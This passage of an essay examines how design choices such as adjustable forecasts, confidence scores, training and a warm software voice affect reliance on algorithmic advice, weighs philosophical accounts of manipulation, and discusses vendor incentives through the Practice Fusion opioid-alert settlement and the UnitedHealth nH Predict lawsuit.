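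*Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) tested another message, a label that presents an algorithm as able to learn. In five studies with 1,167 participants, people used algorithms more on financial and health tasks when the algorithms had this label. The label's effect on use grew once the advice passed a certain level of accuracy, so participants gave some weight to quality. But a system that can learn may still perform badly now, so users need its current record to decide whether to follow it.

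### Letting people adjust a forecast

The best-known remedy for underuse gives users a little control over the model's output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict high school students' rankings on a national maths test from nine facts about each student. A statistical model used the same facts, and participants learned that its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In the first experiment, of 288 people, only 32% chose the model if they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and their predictions were more accurate as a result.

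The amount of control hardly mattered. In a second experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. When they could adjust the forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71% chose it, compared with 71% for a limit of 5 and 68% for a limit of 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can barely reduce an average error of 17.5.

This suggests that the option to adjust pleases people rather than informs them, since participants already knew how accurate the model was. In a supplementary experiment, people were also more willing to use the forecasts of a past participant with no expertise if they could modify them. The option to adjust would therefore increase the use of poor advisers as well as good ones.

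In a third experiment, 818 participants made a first round of forecasts using an assigned method, learned how far off they had been, and then chose a method for another round. Those who had been free to adjust the model were more satisfied with the process and rated the model more highly relative to themselves. In the next round, 30% of them chose to use the model unaltered, compared with 12% of those who had been required to use its forecasts unchanged. Part of this difference may arise because the second group never found out how accurate their own forecasts would have been. The table shows the average errors in the later round.

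| Method chosen | Average error (percentiles) |
|---|---|
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |
| Model's forecasts, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Model's forecasts, unadjusted | 18.2 |
| Model's forecasts, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.9 |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, so there is no sign that people's adjustments caught the model's mistakes. The option to adjust the model's output made people rely on it more, whether it was right or wrong. They did better than people who worked alone because they stayed close to the model, which was much better than they were.

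*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* repeated the test with 280 people who predicted hourly bike rentals. Of those who could adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% chose it, compared with 51.1% of those who could not. Average error fell from 128 bikes to 110, and to 100 in a group that saw every prediction and could change it freely. The model's own average error was about 80. Of the 165 people who could change its predictions, at most 67 beat it, and some of them would have done so by luck. The researchers also showed some participants charts of how weather and time of day affected the model's predictions. The charts, which might have helped participants judge the model, had no significant effect on how many chose it or how accurate they were.

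Letting users adjust an algorithm's estimates can also reduce accuracy. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) used the same maths-test task, but its 292 participants chose between an algorithm's estimates and equally accurate ones from another person. Participants chose the algorithm in 66% of cases when they could not change the estimates, and allowing changes raised this by 7 percentage points. The estimates were already filled in, much like the default in the radiologist's report, yet participants changed 63% of them. Average error rose slightly, from 17.4 percentiles to 18.0.

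Participants also relied more on the algorithm's least accurate estimates, which is the opposite of selective reliance. They changed 60% of the least accurate quarter and 64% of the rest, and they made smaller changes to the least accurate ones. However, they had no feedback on their performance and no information that the algorithm lacked. A doctor who has examined the patient might do better.

The experiments found different effects on accuracy mainly because they made different comparisons. Dietvorst and colleagues compared people who could adjust the model with people who mostly refused to use it, while Sele and Chugunova compared people who could adjust an estimate with people who had to accept it. If a hospital let all its doctors adjust a tool's output, those who now ignore the tool might therefore make better decisions, while those who already follow it might make worse ones.

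### Confidence scores and reflective questions

An interface can also inform users about individual answers or make them think harder. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested six designs on 108 people. Each person answered 20 questions about planning meals for someone with diabetes, first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then with the help of one of the designs.

In these results, people followed bad advice about as readily as good advice. When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer 42% of the time. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they switched to a wrong answer 46% of the time.

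Participants who saw the AI's confidence in each answer, next to an estimate of their own chance of being right, became significantly more accurate. Their trust in the AI did not rise, and if anything fell slightly. Participants who had to consider questions from the AI about its suggestions did not become significantly more accurate. They also rated their design lower for ease and usefulness than people who read a plain text explanation rated theirs (3.9 against 5.4). The paper's text and tables give conflicting results for several other designs.

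It is not clear that the confidence scores made people more selective about when to follow the AI. The AI was right 77.5% of the time and participants working alone were right 64.6% of the time, so any design that got people to follow the AI more would have tended to raise their accuracy. Each design had only 18 users, and a significant gain with one but not another doesn't establish that the first is better. Still, a confidence score can vary with the quality of an answer, unlike the option to adjust a forecast.

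### Accuracy figures and practice with feedback

Telling users how accurate a tool is gives them a reason to rely on it. *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information* (Cillo, Sessa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people received advice from human experts, algorithms, or systems that combined the two. Participants expected the combined systems to be the most accurate but did not follow their advice more. Stating accuracy figures increased the use of advice from all three sources, and participants used advice from the more accurate sources more.

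Showing doctors an honest accuracy figure encourages a kind of selective reliance, because it would increase their reliance on a bad tool less than on a good one. But a single figure doesn't help a doctor decide which of a tool's answers to doubt.

Feedback can teach people to tell good advisers from bad ones even without a stated figure. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, describe an experiment in which Yaniv and Kleinberger randomly paired people with a good or a poor adviser on general knowledge questions. As they learned the correct answers, people with the good adviser came to give its advice a weight of 0.52, compared with 0.26 for those with the poor adviser, where 1 would mean adopting the advice completely.

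But good information doesn't always correct underuse. In another experiment that Pálfi and colleagues describe, students adjusted drug doses to keep the vital signs of imaginary intensive-care patients within safe limits. The researchers told the students that the algorithm's advice was good, and the students could watch how the patients responded, yet they gave the advice a weight of only 0.25. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues had seen the AI's performance figures, but they also underweighted the AI and double-counted shared evidence.

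These experiments mostly concern how much people rely on an adviser overall. They don't establish that practice teaches people to tell which of a tool's answers are wrong, which would be the purpose of the radiologist's practice scans. A hospital that tried such scans would have to measure how often she accepted the tool's correct findings and, separately, how often she accepted its wrong ones.

Designers should check that people are underusing a tool before trying to correct it. In a study by Pálfi and colleagues, British general practitioners estimated the risk of bowel cancer in imaginary patients and then saw the result of an established risk calculator. On average, they gave the calculator's result as much weight as their own judgement, which is much more weight than people give to advice in most such experiments. Ordinary use may also correct some underuse. In *Do People Recover from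 Algorithm Aversion?* (2023), 87 people made a series of forecasts with an algorithm's help. They didn't turn against it immediately after bad advice, and their reliance on it seemed to grow over time.

### Objections to training

Practice takes time that clinicians may not have. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff reply that many boosts take between a few minutes and a few hours, though someone still has to prepare them. Whether the practice is worthwhile depends on how often the doctor uses the tool. Suppose that for a year after two hours of practice, she is right in an extra 10% of her disagreements with the tool. If she has 20 disagreements a month, she will make 24 fewer errors that year, or one fewer for every five minutes of practice, but if she has one a month, she will make only about one fewer all year.

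A boost also needs a willing learner, and people who overrate their judgement may see no need for one. A hospital can require doctors to practise, but it can't make them take an interest, and requiring it removes the freedom to decline that makes boosts attractive. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff suggest offering training when people feel a need for it. A radiologist may be more interested just after the tool has caught something she missed.

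Skills may fade too. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff describe a study in which Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer used a computer tutorial to teach people to turn probabilities into frequencies. Performance had not dropped after 15 weeks. This is encouraging, but the rules of probability don't change, whereas a vendor may update an AI tool several times a year.

Teaching users a tool's weaknesses can do harm once the vendor has fixed them. Suppose a radiologist disagrees with a tool about 50 masses and 50 calcifications. The tool is right about 45 of the masses but only 15 of the calcifications, so she learns to follow it on masses and overrule it on calcifications. If an update then makes it right about 40 of the 50 calcifications, she will be wrong about those 40 if she keeps overruling it.

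| What she does | Correct before the update | Correct after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the tool every time | 60 | 85 |
| Follows it on masses, overrules it on calcifications | 80 | 55 |

Training adds 20 correct decisions before the update but leads to 30 fewer afterwards. It does harm because its effect lasts, which is supposed to be an advantage of boosts. The hospital could repeat the exercise after each major update, using only the types of case on which the tool has changed. It could also teach users skills that don't depend on the version, such as keeping a tally of their disagreements with the tool or asking whether it has seen anything they haven't.

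### When a nudge is the practical choice

A nudge is sometimes the only measure that can work in time. A doctor covering one night shift at an unfamiliar hospital can't spend two hours practising with its software before she reads an urgent scan. Training is also impractical for a tool a doctor uses twice a year, or one that changes every week. In such cases a default can prevent errors if the hospital has good evidence that the tool is right often enough, given the harm each kind of error does.

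The hospital can also make the nudge selective, even if the doctor isn't selective about when to trust the tool. In the example above, it could fill in the tool's findings for masses and leave the form blank for calcifications. A radiologist who kept every filled-in finding and otherwise relied on her own reading would get 80 decisions right without learning anything about the tool. After the update, the hospital could fill in both and raise the figure to 85 for every such radiologist at once. The trust-adaptive assistant that Srinivasan and Thomason tested steers people similarly, but it responds to the user's trust rather than to the tool's record.

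However, this moves the judgement from the doctor to whoever chooses the settings. If the hospital doesn't notice that an update has made the tool worse on masses, the default will spread the new errors to every radiologist, including those who would have caught them. A hospital without the outcomes needed for practice cases can't set a sound default either, because it doesn't know when the tool is right.

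Boosts have another advantage for people who use many tools. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff note that no policy maker controls every setting in which people choose, and that companies design many of those settings for their own purposes. A doctor who works at three hospitals may use tools with three different vendors' defaults in a week. If she knows how to check a tool's record and when to doubt its answers, she can use that skill at all three.

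The two approaches can work together. A hospital could fill in reports by default with the findings that its own records support, while its radiologists work through practice scans. It could also leave a random sample of reports blank, so that the radiologists still read some scans on their own and the hospital can check whether the default still helps.

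## Whether a trust cue that benefits the user can still be a wrong

A default setting or a friendly manner may lead a doctor to better decisions without teaching her anything about the tool. Some philosophers think such influence can wrong a person even if it helps her, and they usually discuss it as manipulation. The word generally refers to ways of getting people to act that are neither rational persuasion nor coercion, such as guilt trips and nagging. Philosophers disagree about which influences count as manipulation and what is wrong with them.

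A hypothetical hospital uses diagnostic software that reads its findings aloud. The software flags disease in 100 patients whom their doctors would otherwise have sent home, and 80 of the flags are correct. When the software speaks in a flat voice, doctors accept half of the correct flags and half of the incorrect ones. The hospital then gives it a warm voice, which sounds the same whether a finding is right or wrong, and doctors accept 70% of the flags.

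| Voice | Diseases diagnosed | Diseases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Warm | 56 | 24 | 14 |

The hospital only wants to help patients, and it doesn't tell the doctors why it changed the voice. Real doctors might not respond this way, since experiments on human-like chatbots have had conflicting results. But if they did, would the hospital have done anything wrong?

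### How theories of manipulation judge the voice

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on a person's decisions. An influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and can't easily become aware of it because it violates assumptions that are usually reliable. Someone who sees a graphic warning on a cigarette packet can work out roughly why it is there. But if the alcohol lobby turned out to have paid for the warnings to make smokers drink instead, the influence would have been hidden. A doctor who hears a warm voice probably assumes that the hospital wanted the software to be pleasant to use. The hospital actually wanted her to accept more flags, so on this account it has manipulated her.

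The good result doesn't change this verdict. Susser and colleagues imagine friends who know that you plan to spend the evening drinking and that you think you shouldn't. They post articles about alcohol's calories where you are likely to see them, and you stay sober. You have made the choice you think best, but your friends have still manipulated you because you didn't know about their plan. This is true even though the articles, unlike the warm voice, contain real evidence. So a hospital would also manipulate its doctors if it secretly arranged for them to come across true reports of the software's successes.

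Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that this definition makes manipulation depend on what the target notices. If one doctor guesses why the voice changed and another doesn't, the hospital has manipulated only the second, although it treated them identically. Susser and colleagues partly avoid the problem by focusing on manipulative practices, strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A hospital can judge its plan by that standard before any doctor hears the voice.

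Klenk himself defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether his method reveals any reasons that person has to do so. The hospital knows that 80% of the flags are right, which is a good reason to accept them. But it chose the voice because the voice works, and would have chosen it whether or not it revealed that reason. Klenk's definition includes well-meaning designers who care about people's reasons but pick whatever method is most effective, so the voice clearly counts as manipulation. His criticism is mild, though, because he doesn't think manipulation is wrong by definition. He suspects that it is often permissible, as when parents influence young children. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, he describes the manipulator's fault as negligence.

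*The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised 2026), reviews several rival accounts of manipulation. Moti Gorin suggests that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. The warm voice fits this description, because it would sound just as warm if the software were useless. Massimo Renzo (2025) holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. The second possibility lets his account cover beneficial cues. The doctor has good reason to accept most of the flags, but if she accepts them because the voice puts her at ease, she does the right thing for the wrong reason.

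Whether that is true of her depends on how the voice works. She may have already known the software's record and rejected its flags because the flat voice irritated her. In that case, the warm voice would remove a distraction and let her act on the record. The hospital could check this on old scans by giving the warm voice to a tool that doctors know is usually wrong. If they accepted many more of that tool's flags too, they could not be doing so because of its record.

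Noggle points out that accounts of this kind also need to specify which reasons they mean. On the day the software arrives, the doctor has reason to follow it in the sense that it is accurate, but she hasn't yet seen evidence of that. The voice moves her towards trusting the software, which the facts support but her own evidence does not yet.

Other philosophers treat manipulation as a kind of trickery. In a 1996 paper, Noggle described it as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to them. A belief should be true, for example, and an emotion should suit the situation. If the voice leads a doctor to believe correctly that about 80% of the flags are right, her belief is not faulty. If she comes to think the software is almost always right, or feels that it cares about her patients, that belief or feeling is faulty. But Noggle counts an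 influence as manipulative only if the influencer regards the intended state of mind as faulty. A manager who plays the recording and sincerely thinks that doctors should feel at ease with the software would not be manipulating them, but one who plays it while privately thinking the feeling is foolish would be.

Anne Barnhill adds the condition that the person must fall short of the ideals in ways "typically not in her self-interest", or in ways that will probably work against her in the situation at hand. Because of the word "typically", one good result doesn't show that the hospital did nothing manipulative. If people who trust a product because of its friendly voice are usually worse off, the warm voice can count as manipulation even though it helps this time. If we consider only voices that hospitals add to accurate tools, it may not count. Barnhill's condition also concerns the doctor's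 interests rather than her patients'. The doctor benefits from missing fewer diseases, but she and her colleagues also have to answer for four more false alarms.

The warm voice is easiest to defend if manipulation is understood as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986) give the example of a physician who makes clear he will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. She takes it, although he hasn't convinced her that she should. A warm voice makes no such threat, and a doctor can ignore it without penalty. It would start to exert pressure if it sounded hurt whenever the doctor rejected a flag. However, most writers who discuss pressure regard it as only one form of manipulation, so a voice that exerts no pressure could still be manipulative.

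The verdicts can also differ if nobody chose the voice deliberately. A program might try 20 voices and keep the one that gets doctors to accept the most flags, without anyone thinking about warmth. Susser and colleagues say manipulation requires an intention to hide the influence, and Renzo says it requires an intention to interfere with people's reasons. The hospital may not have manipulated anyone under these definitions, but under Klenk's it may have done so by not caring how the winning voice worked. He seems right that automating the choice doesn't excuse the hospital, because the hospital decided what the program would reward.

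According to Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Barnhill has since advised philosophers to avoid getting stuck on definitions by asking which feature of an influence worries people when they call it manipulative, and whether that feature really is a problem. Here the worry is that doctors change their decisions about patients because of something unrelated to whether the findings are right.

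### What could be wrong when the result is good

Few if any philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) argues that the deeper harm is to people's autonomy rather than their economic interests. In their longer article, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum explain that autonomous people can endorse the reasons for their choices as their own. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment even though a decorator might do it better.

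Taste matters in choosing a sofa, but a patient gains nothing from a diagnosis that reflects her doctor's taste. The doctor mainly wants to get the diagnosis right, and the software's warm voice usually helps her do that. But she must also be able to explain her decisions. If a patient asks why she ordered a biopsy, she will mention the scan or the software's finding, and may not realise that she would have rejected the same finding if the software had delivered it in a flat voice.

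Sarah Buss doubts that manipulation undermines autonomy, because the target still makes her own choice. She adds that autonomous people wouldn't reject all manipulation, and gives the example of romantic love, which often involves some. One reply is that people are less able to achieve their own aims if they have false information about how to do so. On this view, the doctor can complain if the voice makes her overestimate the software, but not if it corrects her opinion of it.

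Even manipulation that supports someone's autonomy may be objectionable. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle imagines a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a man who manipulates her into sticking to her decision. He may be right to do it, but it would be better if he could help her without manipulation. Philosophers call such an act pro tanto wrong, meaning there is a real moral objection to it that other considerations can outweigh.

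Renzo explains the objection by saying that manipulation fails to respect the person. A manipulator uses someone's capacity to make decisions for his own ends. Renzo thinks he does this even when his end is her good, because he still imposes that end on her instead of leaving her free to choose. Claudia Mills similarly writes that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason is as useful to him as a good one. The hospital could have offered its doctors a good reason, the software's record, but it used the voice instead and so treated their judgement as an obstacle.

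Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, denies that manipulation is even pro tanto wrong. He argues that no wrong-making feature, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case of manipulation. He counts much everyday kindness as manipulation, including soothing someone's insecurities by non-rational means to make a conversation easier. Giving the software a warm voice might seem equally harmless if a doctor distrusts it because talking machines make her uneasy.

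If Cohen is right, calling the voice manipulative isn't enough to condemn it, but the voice could still involve one of the features he lists. The hospital is trying to change medical decisions, whereas someone who soothes a nervous guest usually isn't trying to change her mind about anything important. And unlike a hesitant colleague, the software sounds just as warm about the 20 patients it has wrongly flagged.

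Sophie Gibert argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong only because it infringes some other right. If so, a critic of the voice would have to name the right it infringes. It might be a professional's right to know why her employer has changed an instrument she relies on, since she may take the blame for its mistakes. It is less clear that she has a right to a voice that doesn't affect her, because any voice might.

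Another objection is that the voice could damage the doctor's later judgement. If she gets used to trusting warm voices, she may also trust one in another vendor's tool. Suppose that tool also flags 100 patients, but only 30 of them have the disease. If an equally warm voice raises her acceptance rate from 50% to 70%, she will correctly diagnose 6 more patients but accept 14 more false alarms. And if she finds out why the hospital changed the voice, she may start to doubt the hospital's accuracy figures. The hospital could limit these harms by checking every tool it uses, but that wouldn't answer Renzo's objection.

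### Paternalism and harm to patients

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choices for her own good. If a woman uses the software at home to decide whether to see a doctor about a mole, a designer who gives it a warm voice for her sake is acting paternalistically. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) presents two objections to both manipulation and paternalistic coercion. One is that they insult people's dignity and fail to respect their autonomy. The other is that they substitute outsiders' choices for those of the people whose lives are at stake, and who probably know more about those lives.

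When a doctor rejects a correct flag, patients bear the harm, so the hospital influences her mainly to protect them, which isn't paternalism. The objection about outsiders is also weaker because the doctor's own life isn't at stake, although she may know things about the patient that the hospital doesn't.

Preventing harm to others can justify manipulation in extreme cases. Noggle describes an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb, which seems justified. Susser and colleagues accept that manipulating a kidnapper might be justified, but say the manipulation still does harm that must count against its benefits.

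Unlike a terrorist, a doctor who rejects too many flags wants to protect the same patients as the hospital, and she might well respond to evidence. If manipulating her is pro tanto wrong, the hospital should first try open methods, such as showing her the software's local record. Suppose the record alone raised acceptance to 65%. Doctors would then diagnose 52 of the 80 patients, compared with 56 with the warm voice, so the voice would add only 4 diagnoses, not 16. Four missed cancers might still matter more than the wrong to the doctors, but the case for the voice would be much weaker.

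Permission to give someone an order doesn't include permission to influence her without her knowledge. A hospital may be allowed to order doctors to take a second look at every flag, but that doesn't entitle it to use a friendly voice to get them to do so. The voice is milder in that doctors can ignore it, but a doctor who receives an order knows what the hospital wants and can argue against it. Susser and colleagues make a similar point about coercion, which removes acceptable options but leaves people able to decide consciously how to respond.

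Anyone who appeals to patients' interests also has to count the four additional people who receive false alarms. Most people would accept those false alarms in exchange for 16 more diagnoses if a flag leads only to a blood test, but they might not if it leads to risky surgery.

### Whether any interface is neutral

Defenders of nudges often point out that designers can't avoid influencing people. A surgeon describing an operation has to give its survival rate, its death rate, or both in some order, and patients may respond differently depending on the choice. Software that speaks must have some voice, and a flat one may make doctors trust it less. If every option has an effect, it seems odd to blame a hospital for choosing the one that helps patients.

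Noggle replies with the example of a man riding a crowded subway car to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door. Similarly, we can't justify using influence deliberately just because some influence is unavoidable.

This reply defeats the neutrality argument as a general excuse, but it doesn't show that the hospital has done wrong. The man on the subway harms his rival for his own benefit, while the hospital is trying to help patients. Once the hospital knows that doctors miss 40 diseases with the flat voice and 24 with the warm one, choosing the flat voice would also be deliberate.

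However, the hospital may be able to display the findings as text, let each doctor choose a voice, or use the voice that doctors find easiest to understand. These choices would still affect how many flags doctors accept, but the hospital wouldn't be making them for that purpose. The neutrality argument is even weaker for additions such as an "expert-level AI" label, since a designer can leave the label out.

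The hospital's purpose can also change. It might choose the warm voice because doctors find it less tiring, and later discover that they also accept more flags with it. On Susser and colleagues' account, the original choice would not be manipulation, because the hospital didn't intend a hidden influence. If the hospital then kept the voice for its effect on acceptance without telling the doctors, that decision would be harder to defend.

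### Disclosure and consent

The hospital could tell doctors that it chose the voice because they accept more findings when they hear it. Susser and colleagues don't think it would also have to explain the psychology, as long as doctors understood roughly what the voice was for. In their view, telling them would end the manipulation, because doctors could then consider the hospital's aim when deciding. A doctor who still let the voice sway her would be acting for a bad reason, but the decision would be her own.

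Klenk disagrees, because he thinks people can manipulate others openly. He imagines an online marketing expert who sees more and more ads for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She hadn't planned to have children, but she begins to reconsider, even though she knows exactly how the targeting works. Klenk also cites Allen Wood, who finds manipulation without deception "more appalling than reassuring".

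The accounts differ further if the hospital makes the voice sound warmer for more reliable findings and doctors know it does. The table shows whether each version of the voice would probably count as manipulation.

| Account of manipulation | Purpose not disclosed | Purpose disclosed | Informative voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes | No | No |
| Failure to track reasons | Yes | Yes | No |
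| Trickery | If it causes a faulty state of mind | If it causes a faulty state of mind | No |
| Pressure | No | No | No |
| Carelessness about revealing reasons | Yes | Yes | No |

Dowding and Oprea (2024), in *Manipulation in Politics and Public Policy*, propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" to measure how manipulative an influence is. The hospital could use this idea by asking whether the voice would still work if doctors knew its purpose. It could also find out by experiment, but it would have to separate the effect of the voice from the effect of the notice, because a notice that 80% of flags are right is good evidence in itself. If doctors who had read the notice accepted 65% of flags in both the flat voice and the warm one, the warm voice would be unnecessary. If they accepted 65% in the flat voice and 70% in the warm one, the warm voice would still be influencing them without giving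 them a reason.

Consent answers more of the objections than disclosure does. A doctor who knows she dismisses too many good flags late in a shift might ask for the warm voice herself. The hospital would then be helping her pursue her own aim, so Renzo's complaint that a manipulator imposes his ends on people would be much weaker.

Each doctor must be free to refuse the warm voice, though. If the head of department asks each doctor to agree and notes who doesn't, the doctors will feel pressure to say yes. A staff vote wouldn't solve this, because the majority can't consent on behalf of a doctor who voted against the voice. The hospital could instead keep the flat voice as the default and let each doctor switch whenever she liked. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent, so the hospital also shouldn't use the warm voice to ask for her agreement.

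The hospital still has duties to patients when their doctor consents to the software's warm voice. The patients haven't agreed to it, and they bear most of the harm if the software becomes less accurate and the doctor keeps accepting its flags. The hospital would therefore have to keep checking the software's accuracy even if every doctor had asked for the voice.

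## What vendors and deployers gain when users trust more

The hospital that gave its software a warm voice only wanted to help patients. The company that makes such software also wants to sell it, and the manager who bought it may want to show that she chose well. When doctors follow more of the software's advice, the company and the manager can both gain even if the advice is wrong and patients don't benefit.

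Suppose a vendor earns $1 each time a user gives up her own judgement and follows the tool's. A friendlier design raises the share of advice that users follow from 40% to 80%, whether the advice is right or wrong. The table shows the results for 100 yes-or-no disagreements with a better tool and with a worse one. The last column deducts $2 for each piece of wrong advice that a user follows.

| Tool right in disagreements | Advice followed | Correct decisions | Vendor's income | Income after deductions |
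|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40 | 46 | $40 | $16 |
| 70% | 80 | 62 | $80 | $32 |
| 40% | 40 | 52 | $40 | −$8 |
| 40% | 80 | 44 | $80 | −$16 |

Without the deductions, the design doubles the vendor's income with either tool, although it adds 16 correct decisions with one and loses 8 with the other. Few vendors charge exactly this way. Many charge per scan or per year, and they gain from trust because hospitals are more likely to renew contracts for tools their staff use. A manager who tells her board that adoption has doubled can make the same mistake without earning anything from it, because her figure would be the same for the worse tool.

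The interests of vendor and user can conflict even when the tool is good. Suppose a tool gives the right advice on 70 of 100 yes-or-no decisions, users follow 80% of its advice whether it is right or wrong, and the vendor is paid for each piece of advice they follow. Suppose also that a new display would help users spot the tool's errors, so that they still followed 80% of the right advice but only 30% of the wrong advice. They would make 77 correct decisions instead of 62, but they would follow 65 pieces of advice instead of 80, so the vendor would lose nearly a fifth of its income. Designers who chose between displays by comparing adoption figures would reject this one, even if they didn't mean to mislead anyone.

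### When reliability pays

Vendors also have commercial reasons to care about accuracy, because a tool that misleads people can lead to refunds, lawsuits and lost customers. The last column of the table shows how such costs could change the vendor's choice. If the vendor loses $2 each time a user follows an error, it gains from raising trust in the better tool but not in the worse one.

More generally, let *a* be what the vendor earns when a user follows a piece of advice, *L* what it loses when that advice is wrong, and *p* the share of disagreements in which the tool is right. The vendor profits from a uniform rise in reliance if

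*p* > 1 − *a*/*L*

If following wrong advice and ignoring right advice are equally harmful, users benefit from trusting a tool more when *p*, the probability that it is right, is above one half. The vendor profits under the same condition only when *L*, its loss each time a user follows wrong advice, is twice *a*, its earnings each time a user follows any advice. If the vendor earns $1 and loses $1.25, it profits from raising trust in any tool that is right more than 20% of the time. If it loses $5, it profits only when the tool is right more than 80% of the time, so it would rather have users ignore a tool that is right 70% of the time, even though following it would help them. Heavy liability could therefore lead vendors to discourage people from using good advice.

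Errors that nobody notices also lower the vendor's average loss. If only one in 100 errors that users follow leads to a complaint, that complaint must cost the vendor $200 to have the same effect as losing $2 on every error. Concern for reputation therefore restrains vendors most when mistakes come to light quickly. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people abandon a forecasting model after watching it err, which gives its maker a strong reason to avoid visible errors. But a patient whose cancer the software missed may not find out for years, and by then the hospital may have changed vendors.

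*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that conversational assistants should have a fiduciary duty to put the user's interests first, as a lawyer does for a client. It accepts that short-term returns favour keeping people engaged, but argues that such a duty can build trust and legitimacy in the longer term. This argument is more likely to persuade a company that expects to serve the same hospitals for a decade than one that must grow rapidly to raise its next round of funding.

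Some deployers lose money when the tools they deploy make errors. In the hiring study by Hoffman and colleagues, the firms spent several weeks training each recruit, so a firm that followed a bad test would have wasted money. Such a firm has good reason to compare the test's choices with its managers' before encouraging them to use it. But a deployer may lose money from only some kinds of error, or someone else may pay it for influence over the users who trust it.

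### Prescribing alerts that a drug company paid for

Practice Fusion made software that doctors used to keep patients' records and that displayed alerts about treatment. In 2020, the company admitted that it had taken kickbacks from a major opioid manufacturer to influence what doctors prescribed, according to the Department of Justice announcement *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*.

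Practice Fusion asked the manufacturer for nearly $1 million to create an alert about pain that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The manufacturer's marketing department provided the money and helped design the alert. In its sales pitch, Practice Fusion promised a good return because doctors would write more prescriptions.

The Practice Fusion case is a real counterpart to the travel assistant that favours hotels that have paid for access. The officials who announced the settlement said doctors relied on the software for unbiased medical information. Practice Fusion took money from a company that wanted to use that reliance to change their decisions. The more readily doctors followed the alerts, the more an alert was worth to a drug company. As with the travel assistant, a record of the software's reliability would not have revealed the problem.

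The government alleged that Practice Fusion had made 13 other deals of this kind. It said drug companies helped choose the guidelines behind the alerts, set the criteria for displaying them and sometimes drafted the wording. It also said the alerts didn't always reflect accepted medical standards. Practice Fusion settled these civil claims, and no court found it liable. Doctors wrote many prescriptions after seeing sponsored alerts between 2014 and 2019, but the department didn't estimate how many they would have written anyway or how many patients were harmed.

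The criminal penalty was a fine of about $25.4 million, plus forfeiture of the payment. If that had been the only cost, a company that thought it had less than about a 4% chance of getting caught could still have expected to profit. The civil settlements added about $118.6 million, although part of that covered unrelated allegations.

Under its agreement with prosecutors, Practice Fusion had to publish documents about its conduct and have an independent organisation approve any sponsored alert before doctors saw it. Such a review can catch a bad motive before it affects a patient. It would be harder to review a chatbot this way, because a chatbot words its advice differently for every doctor and the reviewer could not read each message in advance. The reviewer would have to examine the chatbot's instructions and training, along with a sample of its messages.

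### An insurer and its own predictions

A deployer can profit when its staff rely on a tool, even if no outside party pays it. UnitedHealth Group sells Medicare Advantage plans, which give older Americans government-funded health coverage through a private insurer. In 2020 it bought naviHealth, whose tool nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care such as rehabilitation after leaving hospital. If the tool underestimates that time and the insurer stops paying on the predicted day, the insurer saves money and the patient loses care or has to pay for it.

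Patients and families sued in 2023. They allege that the companies used nH Predict to deny care in breach of their insurance agreements, according to the Minnesota federal court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). Some plaintiffs say they had to pay as much as $70,000 to continue their care, the Star Tribune reported in *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. The plaintiffs also allege that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the predictions.

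The lawsuit followed an investigation by the health news site STAT. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, STAT reported that internal documents showed managers setting a goal for clinical staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. UnitedHealth says it uses the tool only as a guide and bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of each member's plan.

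If staff had to meet a 1% target for each patient, they could hardly have treated the prediction as a guide, since 1% of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, they would have had more freedom in individual cases, but lengthening one stay would have meant shortening others.

No court has decided whether the allegations are true. The judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, and Midpage's summary of *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025) describes the surviving claims as limited to breaches of the insurance contract. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents, granting all or part of the plaintiffs' requests in six of seven categories, according to Becker's (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). In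 September, the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until mid-October to name their experts, so the case was still some way from trial.

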